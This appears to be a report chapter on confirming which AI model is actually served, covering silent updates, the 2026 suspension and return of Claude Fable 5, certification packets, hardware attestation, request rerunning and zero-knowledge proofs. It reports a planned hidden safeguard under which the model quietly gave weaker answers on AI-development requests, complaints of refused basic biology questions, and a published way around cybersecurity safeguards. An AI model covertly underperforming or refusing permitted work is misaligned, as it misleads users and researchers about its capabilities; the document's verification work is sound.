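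*Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (Diana, 2025) is a more detailed complaint. Diana graded the model's fiction on seven qualities, such as subtext and rhythm, with up to two points for each, and gave the earlier answers 14 out of 14 and the recent ones 4. She also published her test prompt, which makes the complaint easier to check than most. However, she graded the answers herself, knowing which were old, and her before-and-after examples in Spanish came from different scenes.

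Her complaint may be correct even if GPT-4o's weights never changed. In late September users had noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a different model from the one they had selected. A reply to Diana quotes OpenAI's help page, which confirms that ChatGPT routes some sensitive conversations to models such as GPT-5 and marks the answers with a note. Diana's test prompt asked for a character struggling with guilt, which the router could well have treated as sensitive. Another user objected that the mobile app did not show the note, and that on a computer it appeared only when the user pointed at a small icon. Routing does not explain everything, though, because Diana wrote that API users had seen the same decline, and the help page describes only ChatGPT.

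OpenAI could have settled much of this without publishing any weights. The snapshot's name and hash from before August 7 and after August 12 would have shown whether the same files came back, provided someone outside the company had stored the first hash. The prompts and routing rules from both dates would have shown whether the rest of the configuration matched. A visible label on each answer would have let users tell GPT-4o's answers from GPT-5's.

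Users could have collected some evidence too. Ideally, they would have run the same prompts many times before August 7 and again after the return, then had the answers compared by judges who did not know which were old. A dated snapshot in the API could have served as a control. If its answers had stayed the same while ChatGPT's changed, the cause would probably have been in ChatGPT and not in the judges' tastes. Most users had only old conversations, which are hard to repeat because they depended on the users' saved memories and custom instructions at the time. Detecting a rare change would also have required a larger set of prompts.

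### Claude Fable 5 before its suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two have identical weights, though the company's later post about Fable 5's return leaves this unclear. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request about cybersecurity or biology in the chat app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. The API refuses the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose the automatic fallback.

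One safeguard originally worked without the user knowing. Fable 5 would still answer requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, but less effectively. Anthropic has since replaced the passage that disclosed this, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it. The methods included changing the prompt, applying steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its answers in some direction) and making small fine-tunes. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

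The safeguard affected about three requests in ten thousand, so a random sample could easily include none of them. The effect on those requests could still be serious, since researchers who benchmarked the model on AI development might have measured the safeguard without knowing it.

AI researchers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and a company spokesperson, who apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the announcement came late on June 10. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

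Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing by users. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with few false alarms. This is a real advantage, but it left users unable to tell a weakened answer from the model's best effort.

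Anthropic promised the visible version "starting this week", with some of the API changes a few days later. The model was offline before the week ended. The public statements do not establish whether the new safeguard had reached every server by then, so the state to be restored may have differed between servers.

### Fable 5's suspension and return

The order arrived on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected that such a narrow finding should not force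 the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users.

A group of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but does not say how many attempts it tested or how varied they were. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more.

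The result covers only one technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that a classifier tuned to a known technique does not stop undiscovered ones, and that the model keeps the underlying ability. Anthropic regards its safeguards as one layer among several and expects people to find more ways around them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that his team had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". CAISI's testing is useful evidence about the safeguards because Anthropic was not the only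 one testing them. But the public knows CAISI's verdict mainly through Anthropic, and the verdict does not show that the rest of the model came back unchanged.

Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that it refused basic biology questions and had become more restrictive on coding tasks. Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding requests would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at recognizing legitimate ones. Other users objected to new usage limits, which affected how much they could use the model but not necessarily how it answered.

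The coding complaint fits the change Anthropic had announced. The biology complaint is harder to explain, because the new classifier was for cybersecurity and Fable 5 had already blocked harmless biology questions before the suspension. On June 10, asking "What is protein?" sent Understanding AI's writer to Opus 4.8, although the same question got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Users in July may have noticed an old restriction for the first time, or Anthropic may have changed the biology classifier as well.

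A benchmark result is also ambiguous. AInauten, a German news site, reports second-hand that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower overall on the Apex Sway test than in June, but answers from Opus 4.8 could account for the drop. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering even before the suspension, and the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. A fair comparison would score the two models' answers separately in both months and report how often the fallback occurred.

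### A restoration record for Fable 5

The record below uses only the public statements described above, except for two additions on system prompts and data retention, which are explained after the record. The last column lists the information missing from those statements.

| Field | Public information | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Suspension on June 12, 2026; return on July 1 | Times when the first and last servers changed |
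| Reason | US export controls, after a report of a way around the cybersecurity safeguards | None |
| Preserved evidence | A 30-day retention rule for customer data | Whether the company archived the full June 12 configuration |
| Target | The product name, "Claude Fable 5" | Snapshot and date of the configuration |
| Source copy | None | Where the restored files came from, or whether they ever left the servers |
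| Weights | Same as Mythos 5's at release; no announced change | Whether they changed; hashes, including those of any small fine-tunes |
| System prompt | Dated core prompts for the consumer apps | Prompts for Claude Code and for individual tools, and whether they changed |
| Safety classifiers | A new one for cybersecurity | Its version and threshold; changes to the other classifiers |
| Safeguard on AI development | A visible fallback, which Anthropic announced on June 10 | Whether the rollout was complete on June 12, and whether the same version returned |
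| Fallback model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Its exact configuration in June and July |
| Precision, software and hardware | None | Everything |
| Tests | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked; CAISI tests of old and new safeguards | Number of attempts, rate of false alarms, tests of unrelated behaviour |
| Approval | The Commerce Department lifted its controls on June 30 | Who approved the return at Anthropic |
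| Remaining differences | The new classifier, and more false alarms in coding | A complete list, or a statement that there are no others |

The weights probably did not change. Anthropic has said in the past that it does not alter a released model's weights without a new version number, as Willison notes, and Fable 5 kept its name. The company also had little reason to retrain the model when a classifier was enough to satisfy the government. But this is an inference from a general policy. A statement in the announcement that the weights were unchanged, together with matching hashes from June and July, would be much better evidence. The hashes would also have to cover any small fine-tunes, since the first version of the hidden safeguard could use them.

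Outsiders can check part of the system prompt. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) explains that Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its consumer apps, including dated earlier versions. The company does not publish the prompt for Claude Code or the extra instructions that the apps add for features such as memory and web search. Comparing the published prompts from June and July would therefore fill only part of this field.

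The prompt recorded in this field also affects users' safety. Anthropic reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and that the company addressed this largely by updating its chat app's prompt. Restoring the right weights with an earlier prompt could remove that protection.

The record also needs the exact version of the fallback model. Anthropic's rule sends flagged requests in the apps to "the most recent" Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 in June. Claude Opus 5 came out later in July. Under that rule, flagged requests would start going to a different model even if nobody changed Fable 5 or its classifiers. A record that contains only the rule would not show when the switch happened.

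In early July, some of the blanks were easier to fill than they are now. Anthropic required that Fable 5 customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate ways around its safeguards. If the company deletes the data after 30 days, the requests from June 9 were gone by July 9. Its engineers would then have had about a week after the return to rerun the earliest requests and compare the answers with the originals.

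The system card's changelog is also incomplete. It has entries for June 11, when Anthropic described the visible safeguard, and June 25, when Anthropic corrected several errors while the model was offline, but none for the classifier introduced on July 1. The card's results on cybersecurity safeguards therefore describe the system as it was in June.

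## Assembling a certification packet and tying it to the served model

A reader who doesn't know about the classifier added in July could easily mistake the June cybersecurity results in Claude Fable 5's system card for current ones. A certification packet prevents this mistake if it identifies exactly which system the testers examined and when the results stop applying. Customers and regulators then need a way to check whether that system is the one answering requests today.

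### What a packet contains

Suppose the pharmacy chain has to show a regulator that its assistant warns customers about dangerous drug combinations. An outside laboratory asks the assistant 400 questions, and the chain assembles this packet.

| Item | Entry in the pharmacy's packet |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Hashes of the weights files, and the exact name under which the API serves them |
| Serving configuration | The full log entry for the day of the test, including the system prompt and the safety filter's threshold |
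| Test methods | The 400 questions, the number of runs, the marking scheme, and a pass mark that the laboratory set in advance |
| Raw results | Every answer with its mark |
| Testers and access | Two pharmacists, whom the chain paid; they used the assistant with its filter on and had no access to the weights |
| Known gaps | No questions about children's doses, and none in languages other than English |
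| Declared future changes | Weekly additions to the drug-interaction database |
| Lapse | Any other change to the weights or the configuration, or the passing of twelve months |

Raw results take up space, but totals can hide a change. If the assistant gives the right warning 392 times out of 400, it scores 98%. After a restoration it may score 98% again while failing eight questions it previously got right. Sixteen answers have switched between right and wrong, and a customer who asks about one of the newly failed combinations is worse off. Some of the sixteen may come from the self-disagreement floor, the normal variation in a model's answers to the same question, so the laboratory should run each question several times and keep all the answers.

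The testers' access limits what they can find. Testing with the filter on shows the pharmacists how the assistant treats ordinary customers, while turning the filter off would show them what a customer might get from the model by finding a way around it.

Without the entry on future changes, the packet would lapse every week when the chain updates its database. But the entry has to be narrow, because if it allowed "routine improvements", the chain could replace the model and still claim to be certified.

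### STREAM and Audit Cards

Two proposals from 2025 list what developers and testers should report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. The criteria grade only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can score well if it lets readers see the flaws. When details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, which then confirms publicly that it has seen them.

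Under one STREAM criterion, developers should name each model version tested, state whether it is identical to the deployed one, and state which safeguards were active. If only an earlier version was tested, they should also estimate how its capabilities differ from those of the released model. McCaslin and colleagues' example gives the date and time of two versions of an invented model and states that the later one is identical to the public release. That is about as precise as a written statement can be, but readers still have to take the developer's word for the match.

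*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test. Its checklist covers the testers' expertise, how the company chose and paid them, and what access and time they had. It also has an entry for obsolescence criteria, the changes after which the results no longer apply, such as substantial fine-tuning, a change to the system's components or a new use for the system.

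| Packet item | STREAM | Audit Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Version tested, and whether it is the deployed one | Version tested |
| Serving configuration | Active safeguards; prompts, tools and other methods for getting the model's best performance | Components tested; tools and prompting methods |
| Test methods | Detailed criteria on format, grading, uncertainty and human baselines | A description, with the details left to other guidelines |
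| Raw results | Summary statistics, and one sample question with its answer | Guidance on interpreting the scores |
| Testers and access | Graders' qualifications | Expertise, selection, pay, conflicts of interest, access and time |
| Known gaps | Limits of the test, and notable disagreements about the results | Limitations, and parts of the system left out |
| Declared future changes | Only predictions of near-term performance | Only plans for repeat evaluations |
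| Lapse | None | Obsolescence criteria |

An author who follows both proposals will have most of a packet but still has to add the full raw results and the declared changes.

### What developers' reports have contained

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving up to two points per item. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for process integrity, which includes conflicts of interest. None gave obsolescence criteria, so readers had to decide for themselves whether the results still applied after an update.

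Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, which they had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria they counted were not met by any report, even in part. All three lacked sample questions, full details of how the testers got the model's best performance, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues had picked some of the most detailed reports available, so other companies' reports were probably worse at the time. They had the impression that reporting was improving.

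Missing details about prompts and numbers of attempts are a particular problem after a restoration. If the second group of testers allows more attempts than the first, the model's score may rise even though the model is the same.

The format of a test can also hide a real difference. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, in which each question had one correct choice. The test's designers at SecureBio recommend a harder format in which the model has to find all the correct choices. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The question sets also differed slightly, but scores in the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. Someone using the easier format to compare a model before and after a restoration could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

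The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is closer to a packet. According to Abraham and Bucknall, it runs to more than 200 pages, compares the model with earlier Opus versions, and states that Anthropic ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is cautious when estimating danger, but it makes a poor baseline. If a restored Opus 4.7 scored lower on the same test, the model might have changed, or the old maximum might have come from a snapshot that Anthropic never released.

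### The chain of custody, link by link

A chain of custody is the set of checkable links from the evaluated model to the model that answers users. Abraham and Bucknall work through the example of GPT-5, one of the best-documented systems they studied.

1. **The evaluated snapshot.** The safety document has to name one fixed version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has forty pages and gives safety scores by category, but it calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. These names refer to product lines, and the models behind them change over time.
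2. **The callable identifier.** Users have to be able to request the evaluated version by name. OpenAI's API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not connect it to either tested system. The date is GPT-5's launch day, so an auditor could reasonably guess that OpenAI had evaluated this snapshot, but could not confirm it from the card.
3. **The served model.** The weights and configuration that produce an answer have to be the ones that the identifier stands for. The API returns a model name with each answer, but the provider supplies that name, and outsiders cannot check it against the running system.
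4. **The governing policy.** Readers need to know which rules on acceptable use applied to the evaluated model. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service and do not refer to snapshots. If a company began to permit a request that it had previously banned, a lower refusal rate might be exactly what it intended.

An auditor who measured a different refusal rate from the one in the card would therefore be unable to tell from the public documents whether OpenAI had evaluated another snapshot, changed the served system or revised its policy.

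Many providers also offer aliases, which are stable names that the provider may point to different snapshots over time. Aliases are convenient for developers who always want the newest model, but a packet that names only an alias does not identify which snapshot it covers.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

In their August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall looked for this chain at nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They call an update silent if it affects users' results and the provider does not disclose it with a named version and an effective date. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and safety evaluations. Some questions are worth more than one point, so the maximum score is 37.

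One person scored all the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access. The evidence has more than 270 rows, each with a source, a date and a quotation, and includes archived pages from up to a year earlier. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently. Each score is therefore easy to check, but nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed.

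Scores averaged 16.4 points and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Meta's hosted API was partly closed to the public during the study, so its score may reflect limited access as well as limited disclosure.

| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
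| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog notes on safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot available in the API | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match an API response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

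The companies evidently do test their models and publish much of what they find. They just don't give outsiders the means to connect those results with the system in use. (Abraham and Bucknall also propose triggers for disclosure and new tests, and find that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service.)

Anthropic is the only company that met the criterion even partially, because of the Opus 4.7 card. The text describes this as a partial success, but the tables count it as a full point because the question allows only a zero or a one. A strict rater could have given it a zero and reported that no company fully met the criterion.

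The bottom result on matching API responses depends more on how the test is worded. In the discussion, Abraham and Bucknall require proof that the served model is identical to the evaluated one. The question in their appendix is only whether an outsider can use public information to map the API model to a published evaluation. Anthropic could arguably pass this easier version, since it offers fixed snapshots and states that it evaluated the released one. The zero is therefore convincing evidence that proof is missing, but weaker evidence that outsiders cannot map the model to an evaluation.

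Two other inconsistencies matter less. The text gives four companies that document behaviour changes to individual versions, while the code beside it gives three. The text also calls Cohere the highest scorer, although the table ranks OpenAI first by 23 points to 22. Cohere leads in percentage terms, by 62.9% to 62.2%, because it has no comparable chatbot and so had a lower maximum score.

### The same model at other companies

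The study also covers seven hosts, companies that run models from several developers. It rates them on four separate questions: whether they reveal the model version, disclose details such as the number format, offer immutable identifiers and keep records of past deployments. AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two.

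These scores seem generous compared with the text. Only Together AI disclosed its number formats, so the other five hosts that scored three points must all have passed the question on immutable identifiers. One of them is Groq, which automatically redirects requests for some old Llama model names to newer models. The question may have been easier to pass than its wording suggests.

A model can also remain available on another host after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. A packet should therefore name the host as well as the snapshot, because the lifecycle and content filters may differ between hosts. If a developer withdraws a model and later restores it, outsiders could compare its answers with those of the copy that stayed in service elsewhere, although any difference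 might come from the host's configuration.

### Ten models under the name deepseek-chat

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has repeatedly changed the model behind its API alias deepseek-chat. Its *Change Log* (2026) lists ten upgrades between May 17, 2024 and December 1, 2025, which are the ten releases in nineteen months that Abraham and Bucknall count. Over that period the alias referred to a version of V2, then V2.5, V3, V3.1 and V3.2. Some versions lasted for months, but V3.1-Terminus lasted only a week, from September 22 to 29, 2025.

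Suppose a school had certified a tutoring program in early June 2024 that used deepseek-chat. On June 28, DeepSeek upgraded the model and announced that the new version was much better at playing different characters on request. The school's software would have kept working unchanged, but the old test results would have been weak evidence about whether pupils could get the tutor to play an unsuitable role.

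DeepSeek named and dated each of these upgrades, so they were not silent under Abraham and Bucknall's definition. A school that read the log would have known its packet had lapsed. It would still have had to repeat its safety tests, because the ten entries list new features and better benchmark scores but no refusal rates.

In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat to V4-Flash and scheduled the name's retirement for July 24. The newer names look more specific, but DeepSeek can reassign them too. On July 31 it replaced the preview model behind deepseek-v4-flash with one that had the same size and architecture but new post-training. Since September 10 the same name has pointed to V4.1-Flash, which belongs to a new family of architectures. DeepSeek calls this arrangement temporary. V4-Pro also changed in August, when DeepSeek (2026) told developers that "Model names remain unchanged".

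A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot, even if it includes a version number. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used undated names that, according to its documentation, refer to fixed snapshots. Whoever assembles the packet has to check the provider's documentation for a commitment that the name refers to a fixed snapshot, and should save a dated copy of the page.

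### Hashed versions at Replicate

Replicate gives every deployed version an identifier based on a content hash, and users can still request old versions through its API. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other companies could also tie their evaluations to fixed versions and have simply not offered the means. This seems right for the weights at least, since even a secretive company could publish a hash of them. The serving configuration is harder because a hash covering every library and compiler would change with each software patch, and customers would often see a new version that behaved just like the old one. Separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the serving software would avoid this.

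An evaluator who uses such a system has to record the exact version. Replicate's API also has a latest_version field, which holds the version the model's owner pushed most recently. A packet that cites this field has the same weakness as one that cites an alias.

Matching hashes show only that the host reports the same version at evaluation and at a later check. Abraham and Bucknall go too far when they write that an evaluator who saved the hash can later verify that the served model is identical, bit for bit, to the evaluated one. The evaluator receives a hash and some answers, but not the files that produced them, so cannot recompute the hash. Comparing the hashes would still expose an update that the host itself recorded under a new hash, which is a real improvement on an alias.

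For the rest, the evaluator has to trust the host to compute the hash from the files it actually loads and to use those files for every request. A dishonest host could serve a compressed model to save money while still returning the old hash, and a routing fault could make an honest host do so by accident. The evaluator also needs to know whether the hash covers any filter in front of the model.

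If the weights are public, the evaluator can also download them, hash them and compare the result with the host's value, provided the host has published its hashing method and hashes the same files. A match would show that the host knows the right hash, but the host could have obtained it from the public files while running something else.

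## Proving which model is running

A client who wants more than the host's word needs evidence from the computation. Protected hardware can sign a statement about what it loaded. An auditor with a copy of the weights can rerun some of the requests, and a provider can attach a mathematical proof to an answer. These methods differ greatly in the resources they need and in whom the client still has to trust.

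### Hardware attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what runs inside. An attestation is a signed statement, here from the hardware, about which software or model it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a version for language models. At the pharmacy chain it would work like this:

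1. The enclave starts from a fixed software image, and the chip hashes the firmware and the image as they load. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs the public key together with the measurements, using a signing key that never leaves the hardware.
3. The customer's app checks the signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compares the measurements with the published values for the approved image.
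4. The chain encrypts its weights and sends them into the enclave. The software inside hashes them and stops if the hash differs from the certified one.
5. The app sends an encrypted question. The enclave returns the answer with a signed statement that links the hash of the weights, the question, the answer and the audit result.

The weights arrive after the chip has measured the image, so their hash is only as reliable as the software that computes it. Schnabl and colleagues therefore want providers to publish the image and its build scripts so that anyone can inspect them and rebuild the image. The app should also send a fresh random number for the chip to sign. Otherwise, a provider could reuse an attestation from before it switched models.

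The client no longer has to take the provider's word for what it loaded, but it does have to trust the hardware vendor (Amazon in the prototype) and whoever inspected the image. Someone outside the chain also has to supply the certified hash, because those within it could publish the wrong one. Researchers have broken the protections of such hardware in several ways. Repeating the steps on hardware from several vendors would let each party choose which signature to believe, but a flaw in any one product could expose the weights.

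Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation works only on particular chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. This is a practical obstacle for a company like Anthropic, which serves Claude on three families of chips.

### Running the audit inside the enclave

The same hardware can run the evaluation. The auditor sends encrypted test code and questions into an enclave, and the provider sends encrypted weights, so neither has to show its files to the other. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. A public log stores the statement. When a customer later gets an answer, the app can check that it came from the tested weights. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 don't link test scores to the weights that produce customers' answers in this way.

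In the published design, the enclave releases a single overall score, which can hide changes in individual answers. The auditor's code could avoid this by adding a hash of all the answers to the signed result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small Llama model compressed to four bits and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave ran on ordinary CPUs and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. They report 2.2 times the cost of CPU inference and 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but the second figure seems to compare the GPU with a CPU outside the enclave. In their price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a difference of about 48 times. They expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but in mid-2025 that protection did not cover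 several GPUs working together, which large models require.

Because enclaves have little memory, the design lets a provider audit a compressed copy and deploy the full model. An enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the copy came from the full version. The statement is good evidence of the copy's origin, but not that the two models give similar answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave and the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on the GPU, partly because the two set-ups allowed different lengths of input. The pharmacy would do better to audit the version that answers its customers.

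### AICert and the origin of a fine-tune

If a provider fine-tunes a model while it is out of service, the restored model will have a new hash. An attestation of the new weights would show which file is running but not how the provider produced it. AICert attempts to record how a model was produced. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents it as a joint project of the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security.

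AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most servers. When the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the startup program and important system files. It then links the training code and data to the weights they produce. Millet explains in *AICert v1.0* that the TPM signs the resulting model card with its own attestation key. An auditor who has the training data can hash it and compare the result with the card.

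The proof of concept covers only fine-tuning, requires publicly available data and runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. When it was released, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested its robustness. The verifier has to trust Microsoft, which supplies the virtual TPM that the method uses, although Aguirre and Millet write that the method does not rely on a trusted third party. A matching hash shows that the developer used the declared file, but that file may be poisoned, and Aguirre and Millet list detecting poisoned data as an unsolved problem. Their claim that a verifier can confirm that a fine-tune introduced no backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) is therefore too strong.

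### Rerunning a sample of requests

An auditor who has the weights can check a provider without special hardware by rerunning some past requests on a reference copy and comparing the results. Rounding will make even an honest provider's results differ slightly, so the auditor needs a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding but narrow enough to catch a real change.

Checking an answer is faster than generating it. The server produces the answer one token at a time, while the auditor already has the whole text and can process it in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with the help of computers whose owners the organisers do not trust, and reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. The owners don't know which batches will be checked, earn rewards for valid work and pay penalties for invalid work.

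That project uses TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a method based on the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, the server saves the 128 largest numbers from the model's last hidden layer. It chooses the largest because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. These numbers are packed into 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes per token for the full layer. The verifier recomputes the numbers and counts how many have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its scale. An answer fails if more than 38 exponents differ, and it can also fail if the remaining digits differ too much.

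Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, and each check took 81 milliseconds. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing honest runs from the same experiments, which partly explains the lack of false alarms. They also warn that slight fine-tunes and minor prompt changes are much harder to detect, and a restored model may well have changed in these ways.

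A dishonest provider could also write the answer with a cheap model and then run the certified one over the finished text to get valid fingerprints. To prevent this, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, have the provider and the verifier share the seed that generates the random numbers for sampling. The verifier can then predict almost every token. For each position the software computes

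score = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_p + T·g_p)

Here ℓ is the model's raw score for a token, g is the random number for that token, and T is the temperature. The token the verifier would pick is marked v, and the one the provider sent is marked p. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the verifier gets 6.0 + 0.40 = 6.40 for "may", 5.9 + 0.49 = 6.39 for "can" and 3.0 + 0.20 = 3.20 for "will". If the provider sent "can", the score is 6.40 − 6.39 = 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it sent "will", the score is 6.40 − 3.20 = 3.20, which is suspicious.

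Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on about a million tokens per configuration. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the scores over 300 tokens distinguished runs with four-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in eight bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second method, which compares compressed internal values, detected four-bit weights within two tokens. Like TOPLOC, however, it does not check how the server picked the words.

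Detection is harder when the honest runs come from different machines. With a mix of GPU types, the basic score could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on the 30-billion-parameter model, although other ways of combining the scores could. One honest implementation differed from the reference about as much as the deliberately altered eight-bit version did. Karvonen and colleagues left that implementation out of their main baseline, which is defensible, but it makes the tolerance depend partly on a judgment about which differences are acceptable. After a restoration on new chips, an auditor who widens the tolerance to accept those chips may also accept an undisclosed change.

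The number of requests to check depends on how many the change affects. If a change affects a share p of requests and the auditor checks n at random, the chance of including at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a change affects 1% of requests, an auditor who makes 300 checks has a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected answer. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable 5 would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, so the auditor would have needed about 10,000 checks for the same chance. Both figures assume that one affected answer is enough to reveal the change.

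Anyone can rerun requests for a model with public weights, provided the host uses no hidden prompt. At temperature zero the verifier needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues checked several hosts of a small Llama model this way. For Claude or GPT, the company would have to give the auditor the weights, system prompt and seeds. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines rerunning with hardware protection by running the reference model at full precision inside an enclave, which could let a company keep its weights private. Its experiments covered aggressive compression and replacing a model with a much smaller one, both of which are probably easier to detect than a light fine-tune.

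### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a computation is correct without revealing the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights, much as a hash does. For each answer, the provider then generates a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. A client can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip maker.

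The method is practical because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a server multiplies A by B and claims that the result is C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3], C = [4 6; 10 12]

Semicolons separate the rows. The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 5). Multiplying B by r gives (2, 16), and multiplying A by that gives (34, 70). Multiplying C by r also gives (34, 70), so the claim passes. If the server had put 11 in place of 10, the last number would have been 71. For large tables this takes far less work than a full multiplication, and a wrong result is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems use more complex versions in which the checker never sees the tables. They derive the random numbers from a hash of the provider's commitments, so the provider can't choose ones that would let a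 wrong result pass.

These systems usually need exact whole numbers, while ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic with rounding. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts a model into an integer version and proves its answers exactly, including the random choice of words. On a standard text collection, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the highest probability to the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof applies only to answers from the integer version, so the provider has to serve that version. For certification, the integer version is a compressed model that needs its own tests, because results for the original do not carry over automatically.

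Proving times for other systems appear in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Maverick* (2026).

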